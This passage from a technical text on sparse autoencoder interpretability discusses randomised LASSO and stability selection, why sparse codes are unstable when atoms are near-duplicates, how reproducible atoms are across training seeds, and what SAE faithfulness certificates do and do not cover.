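The randomised LASSO is a part of the method that does not need subsamples. It raises the penalties of randomly chosen atoms, decodes, and repeats with new random choices. In the gene experiment, combining it with subsampling ranked all six unshuffled genes ahead of every irrelevant one.

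Randomizing the penalties also helps in the running example. At t = 0.2, no single λ selects only atoms 1 and 2. Suppose λ = 0.22 and each atom's penalty is doubled independently with probability ½, giving eight equally likely cases. The LASSO selects atom 1 in all eight, atom 2 in six and atom 3 in five, so a selection-frequency cutoff of 0.7 would return the correct support, though only narrowly. At t = 0.4, the method fails because the LASSO selects atom 3 in all eight cases.

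Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomised LASSO can find the correct support even when the condition θ(S) < 1 fails. Their theorem assumes Gaussian noise and requires every set of slightly more than k² atoms to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 2,304 dimensions when more than 47 features are active. It also requires active features to have a strength of at least 0.3k^1.5 · λ, or about 139λ at k = 60.

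### Why sparse codes cannot always be stable

With near-duplicate atoms, no choice of decoder removes the instability. A method is stable if adding or removing one training example never changes its predictions by much. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor argue in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) that a method that favours sparse solutions cannot be stable. Suppose every variable comes in two identical copies. A sparse method puts weight on only one copy. Adding a single example in which the copies differ can move all the weight to the other copy, which completely changes the predictions for any input in which only one of the copies is nonzero.

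Decoding a single activation involves a similar conflict. If two atoms have inner product c, a decoder that handles each of them correctly has to return the code (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. The codes are √2 apart, but the activations are only √(2 − 2c) apart. Somewhere between them, the code must therefore move at least

1/√(1 − c)

times as far as the activation. For c = 0.98 this is 7, and it grows without limit as the atoms become more alike. A ridge term avoids the problem only by returning both atoms for either activation.

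This does not contradict the guarantees for LASSO codes, because near-duplicates never have large margins. If the LASSO selects atom i with a positive coefficient, dᵢ·r equals λ, so the margin of a similar atom j is at most

(dᵢ − dⱼ)·r ≤ ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖₂‖r‖₂.

At c = 0.98 that is 0.2 times the length of the residual, and for identical atoms it is zero.

It is therefore better to report selection frequencies for groups of near-duplicate atoms than for individual atoms. If a decoder selects one of two near-duplicates in each run, and each is selected half the time, both have a selection frequency of 50% and fail a cutoff of 60%, even though the feature they share is present in every run. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that stability selection works only as well as it ranks the variables, and dividing selections between near-duplicates distorts that ranking. Meinshausen and Bühlmann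 suggest counting how often the method selects at least one member of a group, which gives 100% in this example.

One can also report the group's combined contribution to the activation, the sum of ẑᵢdᵢ over its members. For the pair with c = 0.98 and λ = 0.1, switching from one atom to the other changes the code by 1.27 but the combined contribution by only 0.18. If the members represent neighbouring values of a continuous concept, their span and the position within it are more meaningful than the name of any one atom.

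### Which atoms reappear when training is repeated

An SAE's atoms can depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights, even without a dominant direction to cause this. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and k = 64, changing only the seed. Like Delisle and Tan, they matched atoms between runs if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

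On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few atoms were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable atoms were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their descriptions were more often about spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them from the reconstruction had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones to make up for the unstable atoms being active less often.

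The individual unstable atoms did not reappear across runs, but they occupied largely the same subspace. This gives some support for reporting a subspace, but the shared one has an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation's 768 dimensions, or more than 450. Knowing that a feature lies somewhere in it is not very informative. A useful group has to be much smaller, such as a few atoms that replace one another across perturbations of the activation or repeated training runs.

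In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that atoms with closer neighbours were more likely to reappear across training runs. They had expected the opposite, since training could settle on any of several similar directions. They trained SAEs with 8,192 atoms on the language model Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each k, and computed each atom's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. This average predicted whether an atom would reappear in both other runs with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often the atom was active.

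The matches seem genuine, because matched atoms were active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best match had almost no correlation. The finding is compatible with the conflict between sparsity and stability, since near-duplicates were rare in these dictionaries. Crowding here mostly means that several distinct features lie in one region, perhaps because the model represents that kind of content in detail. Only atoms that actually replace one another need to be grouped.

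Six statistics from a single run, including crowding, predicted with an AUROC of 0.869 whether an atom would reappear in other runs, so one can estimate this without retraining. After a billion training tokens, 64% of atoms were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256, where most atoms were rarely active. All runs used the same data order, which probably made atoms easier to match.

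Reproducible atoms are better units to interpret, but reproducibility is a property of the dictionary, not of any one decoding. A decoder can still select a perfectly reproducible atom on a token where the atom's feature is absent.

### What a faithfulness certificate covers

Some guarantees concern the reconstruction as a whole. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a model's activations at one layer with their SAE reconstructions and ask whether the model still predicts text well enough. They limit the original model's expected loss R(M) by

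R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε_loss + Δη.

The proxy is the model running on reconstructions that use only atoms seen in an earlier sample of text. ε_loss is the average difference in loss that reconstruction causes, η is the share of new inputs that need an atom not seen in that sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Each term is estimated from new text, with an allowance for sampling error, and the certificate succeeds if their total is below the loss of uniform guessing.

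For Llama 3 8B, the result depended strongly on the layer. Uniform guessing has a loss of 16.97 bits per token for this model. At four layers between 4 and 16, no amount of data would have produced a certificate. At layer 30, where reconstruction changed the loss by 0.92 bits, 10,000 text samples were enough. The standard is lenient, since layer 28 also passed even though reconstruction there raised the loss from 5.3 to 7.8 bits and changed the most likely next token about half the time.

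Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate does not concern the meaning or causal role of individual features. The certificate also cannot confirm the support, because the later layers of the model receive only the reconstruction Dẑ. In the earlier colour example, dark red and salmon have the same reconstruction, so the model would make the same predictions with either code.
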